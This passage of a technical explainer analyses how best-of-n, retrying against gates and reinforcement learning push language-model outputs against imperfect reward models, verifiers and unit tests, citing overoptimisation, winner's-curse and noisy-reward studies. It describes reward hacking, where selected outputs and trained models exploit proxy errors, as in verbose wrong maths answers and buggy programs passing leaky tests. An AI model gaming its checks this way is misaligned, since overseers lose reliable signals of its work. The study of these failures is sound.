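Total variation is useful for questions about a whole category of outputs, such as patches that touch the login code. Best-of-4 can change any category's share by at most 47 percentage points. The inequality from the first section, which takes the square root of half the KL divergence, gives looser bounds of 56 points for best-of-4 and more than 100 for best-of-64. The chi-squared divergence plus one is the average factor by which the released outputs have become more likely. For best-of-64, this average is at most 32, half the worst case.

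Mroueh also bounds the Rényi divergences, a family with a parameter α that controls how much weight the largest ratios receive. The bound is

[ln(n^α/(α(n − 1) + 1))]/(α − 1).

As α approaches 1, this becomes ln n − (n − 1)/n, which bounds the KL divergence. As α approaches infinity, it becomes ln n, the logarithm of the largest possible amplification factor. For best-of-n, these two bounds differ by (n − 1)/n, which is always less than one nat. The true divergence can be much further from the logarithm of the true factor, as with the data-deleting patches.

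### Adding up selections in series

A patch usually faces several checks before release. Let P₀ be the base distribution and P₁, P₂ and P₃ the distributions after each of three selections. For any patch that survives,

P₃/P₀ = (P₃/P₂) · (P₂/P₁) · (P₁/P₀).

Each ratio on the right is at most the amplification factor of its stage, so the overall factor is at most the product of the three stages' factors. This holds for any kinds of selection in any order.

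The KL divergences of the stages do not always add up to the overall divergence. Taking logarithms turns the product of ratios into a sum, but the overall divergence averages every term over the final outputs, while each stage's divergence averages its own term over that stage's outputs. The stage divergences add up exactly if later selections leave the earlier averages unchanged. Retrying at a deterministic gate guarantees this, because the ratio is 1/p for every output that passes, whichever ones later stages keep.

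Suppose the coding agent retries until a patch passes both the tests and the last section's style checker, which rejects half of the patches that pass the tests. It collects four such patches this way, and a reward model picks the best one.

| Stage | KL divergence | Amplification factor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tests, 19% pass rate | 1.66 nats | 5.3 |
| Style checker, passing half of the rest | 0.69 nats | 2 |
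| Best of 4 | at most 0.64 nats | at most 4 |
| All three | at most 2.99 nats | at most 42 |

The agent writes 42 patches on average, since each of the four finalists takes 10.5 attempts.

When a graded score comes before another selection, adding the divergences of the stages can give a total that is too low or too high. *BOND* (2024), which trains models to imitate best-of-n, relies on the fact that taking the best of n from a best-of-n distribution is the same as taking the best of n² from the original. *Faster WIND* (2024) proves more generally that T rounds amount to the best of n^T. Two rounds of best-of-4 therefore equal best-of-16, with a divergence of up to 1.84 nats. The two rounds taken separately add up to only 1.27, because the sum ignores that the second round favours the outputs the first already made more likely. If the first round instead picks the shortest of four patches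 and the second picks the longest of four such winners, the second undoes much of the first, and the total is 0.46 nats. In both cases, no output becomes more than 16 times as likely as it was originally.

Noisy gates fit the same scheme. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) splits −ln p into the divergence of the released outputs from the base distribution and the average of −ln s over the released outputs, where s is the probability that the gate accepts an output. In the earlier example of a gate that always passes short patches and passes long ones a third of the time, the divergence is 0.144 nats and the average is 0.549 nats, which add up to ln 2. Only the divergence counts as movement. For noisy gates in series, the sum of the −ln p values is an upper limit on the total movement.

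Selection can also happen while an output is still being written. Beirami and colleagues analyse a procedure that draws n versions of each block of text, keeps the one with the highest score and continues from it. The divergence is at most the expected number of blocks times (ln n − (n − 1)/n). The per-block limits can be added here even with a graded score, because each selection acts only on new text. Ten blocks with n = 4 can reach 6.4 nats, ten times the limit for choosing among four complete texts, for about the same amount of generated text. The largest possible amplification factor rises from 4 to 4¹⁰, or about a million.

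This matters for agents whose work passes through a gate at every step. Suppose a task has ten steps, and at each one the gate passes half of the possible continuations, whatever came before. Retrying each step until it passes takes 20 step-attempts on average, as much work as writing two complete solutions. Retrying complete solutions until one passes all ten gates takes 1,024 attempts on average. Both methods produce the same distribution, so the divergence is 6.9 nats either way. A count of retries can therefore greatly understate the optimisation pressure if each retry replaces only a small piece of the work.

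### Movement in either direction

These limits don't depend on how good the score is. For a developer choosing one of 64 patches, the bound is 3.17 nats and the largest factor is 64, whether they pick the best-scoring patch or the worst. Both figures also stay the same if the reward model gives tidy-looking patches higher scores than working ones.

Mroueh proves that if a quantity's distribution under the base model has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, selection can raise or lower its mean by at most σ times the square root of twice the KL divergence. For best-of-64, that limit is 2.5σ. The inequality applies to both the proxy score and true quality. Best-of-n never lowers the mean proxy score, but the inequality doesn't rule out a fall of up to 2.5σ in mean true quality.

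## What experiments found when selection was pushed further

The limits in the last section allow true quality to move in either direction, so only experiments can show which way it goes. The main obstacle is that people would have to judge an enormous number of answers to measure how good the best of n really is, for hundreds of prompts and many values of n, some as large as 1,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this by using a large reward model in place of the human judges.

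### A reward model as the judge

The "gold" model, whose scores counted as the truth, had 6 billion parameters. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, it labelled the one it scored higher as the better answer. The researchers used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A language model then generated n answers to each prompt, a proxy selected the one it scored highest, and the gold model scored that answer.

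As n grew, the proxy score kept rising, but the average gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed

gain = d(α − βd),

where α sets how fast the score rises at first and β how fast selection starts to cost more than it brings. The gain peaks at d = α/2β, where it equals α²/4β, and is back to zero at twice that value of d, or four times the divergence.

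If α is four times β, the gain peaks at d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats, which is reached at n ≈ 147. Best-of-1,000 would still keep 95% of the peak gain and best-of-60,000 about 66%, and the gain would disappear only at around 24 million samples. Going past the peak loses little of the gain at first because the divergence grows only with the logarithm of n.

Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and tested it at n = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold scores well. β shrank smoothly as the proxies grew, so larger proxies allowed more selection before true quality fell. The size of the model writing the answers mattered much less. A model five times as large gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

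Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, d(α − β ln d), which peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). As divergence grew, it raised and then lowered the gold score more slowly than best-of-n did. The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. A KL penalty during training had the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the gold score at a given divergence, though this result may depend on the training settings.

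The smooth curves are averages over many prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy model scored "A sponge" highest at n = 10 (gold score 0.48), an answer about a tornado at n = 100 (−0.34) and one about a pothole at n = 30,000 (0.55). The gold model scored the pothole answer above the sponge because it too is an imperfect proxy for human judgement. The experiment measures only the gap between the two reward models, so it misses any mistakes they share.

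### How much selection the training data supports

More training data also raised the gold scores, but Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. If a proxy learns from M comparisons and selection is limited to a divergence of K nats, the best achievable gain grows as the square root of the smaller of log M and K.

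The derivation assumes that the true quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. As the last section showed, a divergence of K can then raise mean quality by at most σ√(2K). The number of comparisons sets a second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about any others, so they can at most identify the best of those 2M, whose expected quality is at most σ√(2 ln 2M) above the mean. Only some of the 2M responses will suit a given prompt, which lowers this limit further. A simple procedure comes within a constant factor of both limits. It uses all M comparisons to rank about √(2M) responses against each other, then picks the highest-ranked one that a divergence of K allows.

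Once K passes roughly log M, more selection brings no further improvement. Doubling the training data therefore raises the useful amount of selection by at most about 0.69 nats, enough for one more doubling of n. The gain grows even more slowly, as √(log M), which rises by only 40% when the number of comparisons goes from 600 to 300,000.

In this model, too much selection is wasteful but harmless, because an ideal proxy gives an average score to any response it has no information about. But a trained reward model may score some unfamiliar responses far too highly, and more selection makes those responses more likely to be chosen.

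To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons, generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score at any n. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. However, log M explained 99.0%, and a statistical test could not distinguish it from √(log M). For the two larger proxies, the tests favoured √(log M). This form fitted only slightly less well when a third of the labels were randomly flipped.

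These results support the claim that returns to data diminish very quickly. They are weaker evidence for the budget rule, because the researchers found each peak by looking at gold scores rather than by setting K from M in advance and checking how close it came to the peak.

### The winner's curse

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) applies the economists' idea of the winner's curse to best-of-n. When bidders at an auction each estimate the value of the same item, the winner is often the one who overestimated it most. Similarly, the top-scoring answer in best-of-n has probably been scored too high, and the error tends to be larger when more answers compete.

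Suppose a proxy score is true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 64 samples then scores about 3.3 above average, and half of that is quality. With 1,000 samples, the score rises to 4.6 and quality to 2.3. The gap between score and quality grows, but the answers keep getting better. Gao and colleagues prove that with independent normal errors the selected answers always gain quality in proportion to their score, so the decline they observed needs another explanation. They think the main one is that heavy selection finds answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

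True quality can fall only if the answers ranked highest by the proxy are worse than those ranked a little lower. Khalaf and colleagues illustrate this with a formula in which quality rises up to the 92nd percentile of the proxy score, then drops to zero at the very top. Average quality peaks at n = 12 or 13, a divergence of about 1.6 nats. By n = 156, the selected answer is no better on average than a single random draw.

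They also state a theorem that, as n grows, average true quality must follow one of four patterns: steady improvement, a rise and then a fall, a fall and then a rise, or steady decline. They state it for any bounded measure of quality, but it fails for some. Suppose patches are good if they rank between the 50th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and bad everywhere else. The chance of selecting a good one is 40% with one sample, 61% with three, 5% with 45 and 63% with 1,000, so it rises, falls and rises again. The theorem's conclusion is guaranteed only if quality changes direction at most once along the proxy's ranking. A developer who sees quality begin to fall therefore can't be sure that it will keep falling.

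In their main experiment, Khalaf and colleagues trained proxies with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons from a gold model, then used them to select among 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. With some proxies, the gold score showed the familiar rise and fall as n increased, and this pattern was more marked with less training data and when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With others, the gold score fell from the first extra sample. In a few cases, it stayed flat or fell over small and medium n and then suddenly rose.

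Their two remedies limit how hard the system selects. One estimates the best n from a sample of answers with known true scores, and the other uses soft best-of-n and tunes how strongly it favours high scores. Where a peak existed, tuned soft best-of-n reached it and then stayed almost level as n grew. In a separate test, they reversed the proxy's ranking for only the top 5% of 60,000 responses, and the tuned version still did about 10% better than plain best-of-n once n reached about 50. Both remedies need some true scores for calibration. Where the proxy was misleading from the start, the best setting was not to select at all.

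### Right and wrong answers in mathematics

A gold model shares some of a proxy's weaknesses, so it is useful to have results scored by whether the answers are correct. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, using a small Llama model to generate answers and a reward model to select among them. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at n = 512.

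A proposed remedy called "caution" lowers the scores of unusual answers. It trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers from the language model. The network predicts these features badly when an answer is unlike the ones it trained on, so the method subtracts the weighted prediction error from the reward and picks the answer with the highest adjusted score.

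| Test | Selection by | Peak accuracy | Accuracy at n = 512 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | Reward model | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| GSM8K | Reward model with caution | 82.6% | 81.1% |
| GSM8K | Caution alone | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | Reward model | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| MATH-500 | Reward model with caution | 12.3% | 10.1% |
| MATH-500 | Caution alone | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | Reward model | 17.3% | 1.7% |
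| BigBench-Hard | Reward model with caution | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| BigBench-Hard | Caution alone | 22.9% | 22.1% |

The last two tests are harder, and Yu and colleagues trained the second network only on GSM8K. On both of these harder tests, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most ordinary answer worked best. On BigBench-Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks, heavy selection by the reward model left almost no correct answers.

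Part of the improvement on GSM8K comes from formatting. The prompt requires the final number after a particular marker, but the reward model often gave high scores to long, detailed answers that left the marker out. In one example, the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers was a wordy solution with a wrong result and no marker, and caution moved it down to 996th place. Caution partly corrects for the reward model's failure to account for the required format, so the gains might be smaller on tasks without a fixed format. It also makes good but unusual answers harder to select. A comparison still supports the general idea. When the second network predicted the features of a random network instead of the reward model's, accuracy at n = 512 was only 74.9%, even with the best weighting.

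### Why a guarantee for best-of-n gets worse as n grows

Audrey Huang and colleagues explain the rise and fall mathematically in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. They measure a scorer's error by ε², its mean squared error over the base distribution. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that the answer chosen by best-of-n falls short of a good comparison answer by at most

C/n + √(n·ε²),

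where C is larger if the base distribution rarely produces answers as good as the comparison. The first term shrinks as n grows, because a good answer is more likely to be among the samples. The second term grows because of the amplification factor. Selection makes no answer more than n times as likely, so the mean squared error over the selected answers is at most n·ε², and their average error is at most the square root of that. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the typical error is 0.05, this limit is 0.1 at n = 4 and 0.4 at n = 64. At n = 400 it reaches 1, and the guarantee is empty.

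Balancing the two terms gives a best n that grows as ε^(−2/3), so halving the typical error raises the best n by only about 60%. Huang and colleagues also prove that for any n there is a case in which the shortfall is about √(n·ε²), so no better general guarantee is possible. The shortfall may still be much smaller for a particular scorer if its errors are not concentrated among its highest scores.

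Their own algorithm separates the number of samples from the strength of selection. It accepts each candidate with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a cutoff, which makes it a noisy gate with retries. A setting, β, limits the amplification factor to about the range of the scores divided by β, however many samples the system draws, so the guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows. In tests on GSM8K, accuracy stayed roughly level where plain best-of-n declined. Yu and colleagues consider the algorithm too conservative because it rarely beat best-of-n at a well-chosen n. That criticism is fair when developers can find the right n, but they often can't do so for each prompt.

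### Errors with heavy tails

Average error is a poor guide if a scorer is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if a scorer's errors have a heavy tail, the average score it gives can rise without limit while the KL divergence stays close to zero and true quality stays the same.

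Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, so an error above one million has probability 10⁻¹⁸. If training raises that probability to one in 100,000, the average proxy score rises by at least 10 points, but the divergence is only 0.0003 nats because the other 99.999% of outputs follow the same distribution as before. If the probability fell as e^(−t) instead, making errors above 1,000 happen 1% of the time would also add 10 points, but the divergence would be about 10 nats.

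This result mainly concerns reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. In the example, some outputs become 10¹³ times as likely, which best-of-n can't achieve with fewer than 10¹³ samples. Limiting the number of samples therefore protects against such errors in a way that keeping the divergence small does not.

It is less clear whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues found that the scores of two open reward models mostly resembled a normal distribution, though the larger model's scores on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model overrated. If a language model produced the most overrated text they found 1% of the time, its average score would rise by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of about 13 nats. A stronger search could find worse cases.

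Harder selection keeps raising true quality if errors in the score are independent of quality and have light enough tails. But Gao and colleagues saw true quality decline with broadly similar reward models. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because errors depend on quality. In one of their examples, the score is exact for very good and very bad outputs but noisy for those within one standard deviation of average. Nearly every output above a very high threshold is then a mediocre one whose score was inflated by error, so harder selection never raises average quality more than one standard deviation above the starting point.

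### Graded scores and pass-fail gates

All the declines above occurred when a system chose the highest of many graded scores. That includes the GSM8K results, where the truth was right or wrong but the reward model's score was not. Drawing more samples against a fixed gate behaves differently. If G is the mean true quality of passing outputs and F that of failing ones, then making up to n independent attempts and releasing the last failure gives a mean quality of

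G − (G − F)(1 − p)ⁿ.

With more attempts, the average output moves steadily from the base distribution's average towards G, the average of outputs that pass. More attempts at the same task can only raise the average if passing outputs are better than failing ones, and can only lower it if they are worse. The coding agent's share of correct patches, for example, climbs towards 53% without peaking, because extra attempts at a gate don't select outputs from higher up a ranking.

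The argument behind Huang and colleagues' second term carries over, with 1/p in place of n. The limit on how much selection multiplies errors is usually loose with graded scores, but it is exact with unlimited retrying, which makes every false pass 1/p times as likely.

Aouad and colleagues' limit on useful selection applies only to gates trained on comparisons, such as a reward model with a minimum passing score. Unit tests have no M, although they too provide only limited information about a patch.

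The average quality of passing outputs can still rise and then fall as developers make a gate stricter. Kwa and colleagues study gates that pass every output with a proxy score above a threshold. They prove that if errors are independent of quality and have sufficiently heavier tails, the average quality of passing outputs eventually returns to that of the base distribution as the threshold rises. Suppose again that 10% of patches are correct. Each patch's score is an error, plus 5 points if the patch is correct. The error is always at least 1 and exceeds any larger value t with probability 1/t³.

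| Minimum score to pass | Pass rate | KL divergence when retrying | Correct share of passing patches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No minimum | 100% | 0 nats | 10% |
| 6 | 10.4% | 2.3 nats | 96% |
| 10 | 0.17% | 6.4 nats | 47% |
| 20 | 0.014% | 8.9 nats | 21% |
| 100 | 0.0001% | 13.8 nats | 11% |

At a minimum score of 6, every correct patch passes and few wrong ones do. Raising the minimum to 100 increases the attempts needed per release from ten to about a million, and the released patches are hardly better than the agent's first try. Patches pass at that level almost only because of an enormous error in their score, so the 5 points for being correct make little difference. If the probability of an error above t fell as e^(−t) instead, the correct share would stay at 94% for every minimum above 5, and stricter gates would waste attempts without making the released patches worse.

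## How a gate's errors limit what selection can achieve

A gate can err by passing wrong patches or by rejecting correct ones. Whether a stricter gate releases better patches depends on both kinds of error and on how the balance between them shifts as the gate tightens. The standard description of that balance is the *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve*.

Suppose a second model scores each of the coding agent's patches from 0 to 10, and the gate passes every patch that reaches a minimum score. For each minimum, let T be the share of correct patches that pass, and let F, the false-pass rate, be the share of wrong patches that pass. The ROC curve plots T against F as the minimum changes. A gate that passes nothing is at the bottom left, and one that passes everything is at the top right. A reviewer that scored at random would produce the diagonal between those corners, because T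 would always equal F. Unit tests have no minimum to adjust, so they give only one point besides the two corners.

Let π be the share of correct patches in the base distribution. A single attempt produces a correct patch that passes with probability Tπ, and a wrong patch that passes with probability F(1 − π). The pass rate is the sum of the two, so retrying until a patch passes gives

share of released patches that are correct = Tπ / (Tπ + F(1 − π)),

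mean number of attempts = 1 / (Tπ + F(1 − π)).

If 30% of the agent's patches are correct, and the gate passes 90% of correct patches and 10% of wrong ones, the pass rate is 0.27 + 0.07, or 34%. Each released patch then takes 2.9 attempts on average, and 79% of released patches are correct. By Bayes' rule, that 79% depends only on π, the share of patches that are correct before gating, and T/F, the pass rate for correct patches divided by the pass rate for wrong ones. T/F, here 9, is the slope of the line from the plot's bottom-left corner to the gate's point.

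### Tightening the gate

Two reviewers that perform identically at one setting can perform very differently at stricter ones. Suppose reviewer A gives its highest scores almost only to correct patches, while reviewer B gives them to patches with long, confident explanations, even though many of those patches are wrong.

| Reviewer | Wrong patches passed (F) | Correct patches passed (T) | Mean attempts | KL divergence | Correct share of released patches |
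| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 10% | 90% | 2.9 | 1.1 nats | 79% |
| A | 4% | 80% | 3.7 | 1.3 nats | 90% |
| A | 1% | 20% | 15 | 2.7 nats | 90% |
| B | 2% | 10% | 23 | 3.1 nats | 68% |

As the gate tightens towards passing nothing, T/F approaches the curve's slope at the bottom-left corner, s, and the correct share approaches sπ/(sπ + 1 − π). Reviewer A's slope is 20, which gives a limit of 90%, and reviewer B's is 5, which gives 68%. With reviewer B, the stricter gate takes eight times as many attempts and exerts nearly three times the pressure, but releases worse patches. This is overoptimisation, as with the heavy-tailed errors in the last section. A developer using reviewer B gets the highest correct share by keeping the minimum score where T/F is largest.

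A strict gate also rejects correct patches, which matters when attempts are limited. If the system gives up after five attempts, it delivers a correct patch for 71% of bugs with reviewer A's gate at the 4% setting, but for only 26% at the 1% setting. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found the same problem with a language model that judged an agent's patches for SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per issue, requiring a score of at least 0.5 out of 1 cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%. Iyengar's method for choosing the threshold used no gate for one attempt, a lenient gate for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

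### Retrying compared with best-of-n

Dorner and colleagues prove that if every answer is either right or wrong, π and the ROC curve fully determine the accuracy of both retrying and best-of-n on a given question. For best-of-n, it is enough to work out how often a wrong patch wins. Any of the n patches can be the winner, and each is wrong with probability 1 − π. A wrong patch wins if the other n − 1 all score lower. If a share F of wrong patches score higher than it does, each rival scores lower with probability 1 − p(F), where p(F) is the pass rate of a gate set at that point on the curve. Averaging over wrong patches gives

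accuracy of best-of-n = 1 − n(1 − π) ∫₀¹ (1 − p(F))ⁿ⁻¹ dF.

The table applies both formulas to the two reviewers, joining the points given above with straight lines.

| n, or mean attempts | A, retrying | A, best-of-n | B, retrying | B, best-of-n |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 55% | 48% | 55% | 47% |
| 4 | 90% | 69% | 79% | 64% |
| 16 | 90% | 89% | 72% | 74% |
| 64 | 90% | 90% | 68% | 69% |

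Most of the pattern depends on whether the curve is *concave*, meaning that its slope never increases as the gate loosens. The slope at any point compares the correct and wrong patches that a slightly looser gate would let in, so on a concave curve, patches with higher scores are never less likely to be correct. *Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves* (2019) proves that the curve is concave if the score is the true probability of a good outcome. Reviewer A's curve is concave, with slopes of 20, 1.7 and 0.1. Reviewer B's slopes are 5, 10 and 0.1, so its curve is not concave, and its highest-scoring patches are less likely to be correct than those just below them.

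Dorner and colleagues prove that on a concave curve retrying is at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of samples. Retrying holds every patch to the same minimum score. In best-of-n, a patch has to outscore the best of the other n − 1, so the standard varies from run to run. On average it rejects the same share of patches as the fixed minimum does. But when the other patches score low, the standard drops, and on a concave curve this lets in more wrong patches than the higher standard keeps out in other runs. The dent in Reviewer B's curve reverses the effect at 16 samples, because a second-tier patch sometimes wins when the others score low, and second-tier patches are more often correct than top-tier ones. On any curve, best-of-n also has the practical advantages of using a fixed number of samples and being able to run them all in parallel.

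The advantage of retrying disappears with enough samples. A very strict gate and a very large n both release only the highest-scoring patches, so both end at the limit set by the curve's slope in the bottom-left corner. If some correct patches outscore every wrong one, the curve starts above that corner and both procedures reach 100%.

Best-of-n accuracy can fall as n grows only if the highest-ranked answers are worse than those ranked a little lower. Dorner and colleagues prove that, when answers are either right or wrong, such a fall requires a dent in the curve. With reviewer B, accuracy peaks at 75% with 11 samples, then falls towards 68% as more are drawn.

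In Iyengar's data, choosing the highest-scoring answer worked better than relying on a language-model judge on one benchmark but worse on another. The answers came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, and the score combined many weak verifiers. On MATH-500, the highest-scoring answer was right 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% when any answer the judge accepted could be chosen. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the highest-scoring answer was right about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% when a single judge's verdict was used.

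A developer can't predict such a result from a small trial. Accuracy with few samples depends mostly on the top-right part of the curve, which shows how the gate treats the worst outputs, while accuracy with many samples depends on the bottom-left part. The two reviewers' curves coincide from the top-right corner to the point where retrying takes 2.9 attempts on average, so their results are identical up to that point. With more attempts, accuracy rises with one reviewer and falls with the other. Dorner and colleagues prove that if accuracy is known only up to some average number of attempts, its limit could be anything from 0% to 100%. Even if the curve is concave and accuracy is still rising, accuracy could stop at its current level or reach 100%. They prove a similar result for best-of-n.

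To learn the limit, a developer must check many outputs from the top of the scale, and these may be rare. Only 4.4% of patches reach reviewer B's top tier, so a developer who checked 100 random patches by hand would find about four from that tier. Four is too few to distinguish a limit of 68% from one of 90%.

### Tests on mathematics questions

Dorner and colleagues tested the theory with open Qwen3 and Llama models, which both wrote and scored the answers. For each of a few GSM8K questions, they generated 1,000 answers and asked a verifier model to reason about each one and rate its correctness from 0 to 10. In some tests they averaged five ratings per answer to get a finer score. They simulated retrying and best-of-n by resampling these answers, and compared the results with the formulas' predictions from the estimated ROC curve.

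The predictions closely matched the simulated results, to within one percentage point on a question answered by Llama-3.2-3B. On that question, retrying beat best-of-n with both verifiers, even though one verifier's curve was not entirely concave. On another question, answered by Qwen3-1.7B, best-of-n accuracy was almost identical for all the verifiers up to n = 3 and then diverged. But a close match was to be expected, because the curves and the simulated results came from the same 1,000 answers. The questions were also unrepresentative, because the researchers picked the first ones that Qwen3-1.7B got wrong.

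Their tests on the full GSM8K and MATH-500 sets are more informative, since the proofs cover only one question at a time. Qwen3-1.7B wrote the answers, and Qwen3-4B or Qwen3-32B scored them. Retrying stopped after at most 25 attempts. On both sets, best-of-n was less accurate than retrying at the same average number of samples when that number was small, but it caught up as the number grew. On GSM8K, the two verifiers gave equal accuracy with few samples but differed clearly with more.

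### Reinforcement learning on the same gate

Training a model to pass a gate can run into the same limit as retrying, because the best possible policy approaches the retry distribution as the KL penalty shrinks to zero. If passing earns a reward of 1 and the penalty has weight β, that policy multiplies the probability of each passing output by e^(1/β) and then rescales all probabilities so that they add up to one. Its pass rate is

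p·e^(1/β) / (1 − p + p·e^(1/β)).

With the original gate, where p is 34%, the pass rate rises to 58% at β = 1 and to 99% at β = 0.2. As β approaches 0, the share of correct patches approaches 79%, the same as with retrying. Dorner and colleagues therefore suggest that the slope at the bottom-left corner may limit trained models as well as resampling.

Real training may not reach the retry distribution. Dymetman notes that a neural network can easily learn to repeat one passing output, but that reproducing all of them in their original proportions is much harder and sometimes impossible. In a small example with 27 possible sequences of three symbols, the gate passed the nine whose first and last symbols matched. The model's choice of last symbol was based only on the middle one, so it could not represent the retry distribution. At β = 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on three passing sequences,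 and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on one. A coding model that produced only one passing patch for a bug would be right every time or wrong every time on that bug, depending on whether the patch was correct.

The limit also assumes that the gate always gives the same patch the same verdict. If each check errs at random, a correct patch earns an average reward of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, and the policy can learn this difference over many checks during training. At β = 0.2, the best policy would be correct 96% of the time. Retrying would still yield a correct patch only 79% of the time, because each patch is checked only once.

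*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy rewards, notes that if errors depend only on whether an answer is right, they scale the training signal by T − F. In that setting, *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that errors mostly slow learning as long as T − F is positive, but make further training useless or harmful if it is zero or negative. For retrying, however, T − F is a poor guide. A gate with T = 100% and F = 20% has the same difference as the original gate, 80 percentage points, but its released patches are correct 68% of the time instead of 79%.

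*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studied systematic errors, where a verifier consistently misjudges certain kinds of answer. The researchers used a fairly simple task and specified the error patterns themselves. Training was delayed, levelled off or collapsed, depending on the pattern. Neither the overall error rate nor T − F reliably predicted which would happen.

Real gates seem to make both kinds of error. Iyengar found that a third of the 11,015 wrong MATH-500 answers were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Replacing one judge's verdict with a majority vote over nine calls to randomly chosen judges raised the acceptance rate from 51% to 53% for wrong answers and from 93% to 96% for correct ones, and hardly changed final accuracy. On GPQA, where the judges' errors overlapped less, the same change cut the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter and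 raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points with 64 samples.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models from three families against real test suites that let some bugs through. The share of false passes stayed flat in two families and fell in the third, so training did not amplify them overall. But close to half of the reward that leaked through the tests went to programs with real bugs. These programs were concentrated on particular tasks, so an average over all tasks would have hidden the problem.

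### One question and one generator

All of these formulas use the values of π, T and F for a single question. Averaging a gate's error rates over many questions can be misleading, because a gate may be more lenient on easy questions than on hard ones. Iyengar's pooled rates for the GPQA judges gave a predicted gain of 10.0 points from nine calls with 64 samples, about twice the actual gain. Each question's own rates gave a prediction of 4.6 points. A mix of easy and hard tasks also changes how strongly a pass after many failures indicates a correct output.

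The curve depends on the generator as well as the gate. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that a problem's difficulty mainly affects how well a language-model verifier recognises correct answers, while the generator's ability affects how easily the verifier detects wrong ones. The false-pass rate of pass-fail tests also depends on the generator. Iyengar compared the original tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, with a stricter version. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a small and fairly weak model, but 31% of those written by GPT-4o. With a graded score, a developer can offset much of this by raising the threshold for a stronger model. Iyengar adjusted the thresholds of 19 reward models separately for two Llama models, so that each reward model passed 90% of the correct answers from each Llama model. The larger model's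 wrong answers then no longer passed more often than the smaller one's. Unit tests have no threshold to adjust, so a developer who switches to a stronger model has to measure the tests' false-pass rate again.

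## Why passes that take many attempts are more often false

Across many bugs, late passes are usually false more often than early ones, even though for a single bug, as explained earlier, a pass on the tenth attempt is as reliable as one on the first. This happens because the bugs still open at the tenth attempt are not a representative sample of the bugs the agent started with.

Suppose the agent has 1,000 bugs to fix, of which 800 are easy and 200 are hard. Each patch for an easy bug has a 50% chance of being correct and passing, a 1% chance of being wrong but passing, and a 49% chance of failing. For a hard bug, the chances are 1%, 5% and 94%. So about 2% of passes on easy bugs are false (1 in 51), compared with 83% on hard bugs (5 in 6), whatever the attempt number. But most easy bugs get a passing patch within a few attempts, so later passes come increasingly from hard bugs.

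| Attempt | Bugs still open | Hard bugs among them | False share of passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 20% | 4% |
| 2 | 580 | 32% | 6% |
| 5 | 202 | 77% | 25% |
| 10 | 116 | 99% | 76% |
| 20 | 62 | nearly 100% | 83% |

By Bayes' rule, each failure multiplies the odds that the bug is hard by 0.94/0.49, or about 1.9, so nine failures in a row raise the odds from 1:4 to about 88:1. A developer who already knew which bugs were hard would learn nothing more from the attempt number.

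In the earlier example, a cap on attempts didn't change the share of wrong patches among those released, but all hundred bugs had the same mix of correct and wrong patches. Here, wrong patches make up 4% of those released with one attempt per bug, 7% with up to five and 18% with no limit. Raising the cap from five to ten releases 61 more patches, 33 of them wrong.

The false share rises with later attempts only if the tasks that fail most often are also the ones whose passes are least reliable. It can fall if the tasks differ mainly in how lenient their tests are. Suppose that for every bug, 10% of patches are correct, and correct patches always pass. Half of the bugs have leaky tests that also pass 60% of wrong patches, while the other half have strict tests that pass only 1% of them. Most bugs with leaky tests get a pass in the first few attempts, so later passes come mostly from bugs with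 strict tests, and the false share drops from 73% on the first attempt to 19% on the fifth. Real gates can show some of this pattern. Iyengar found that a language model judging patches for SWE-bench Verified was more lenient on easy issues. Experiments are therefore needed to tell whether late passes are worse in practice.

### Unit tests on short programs

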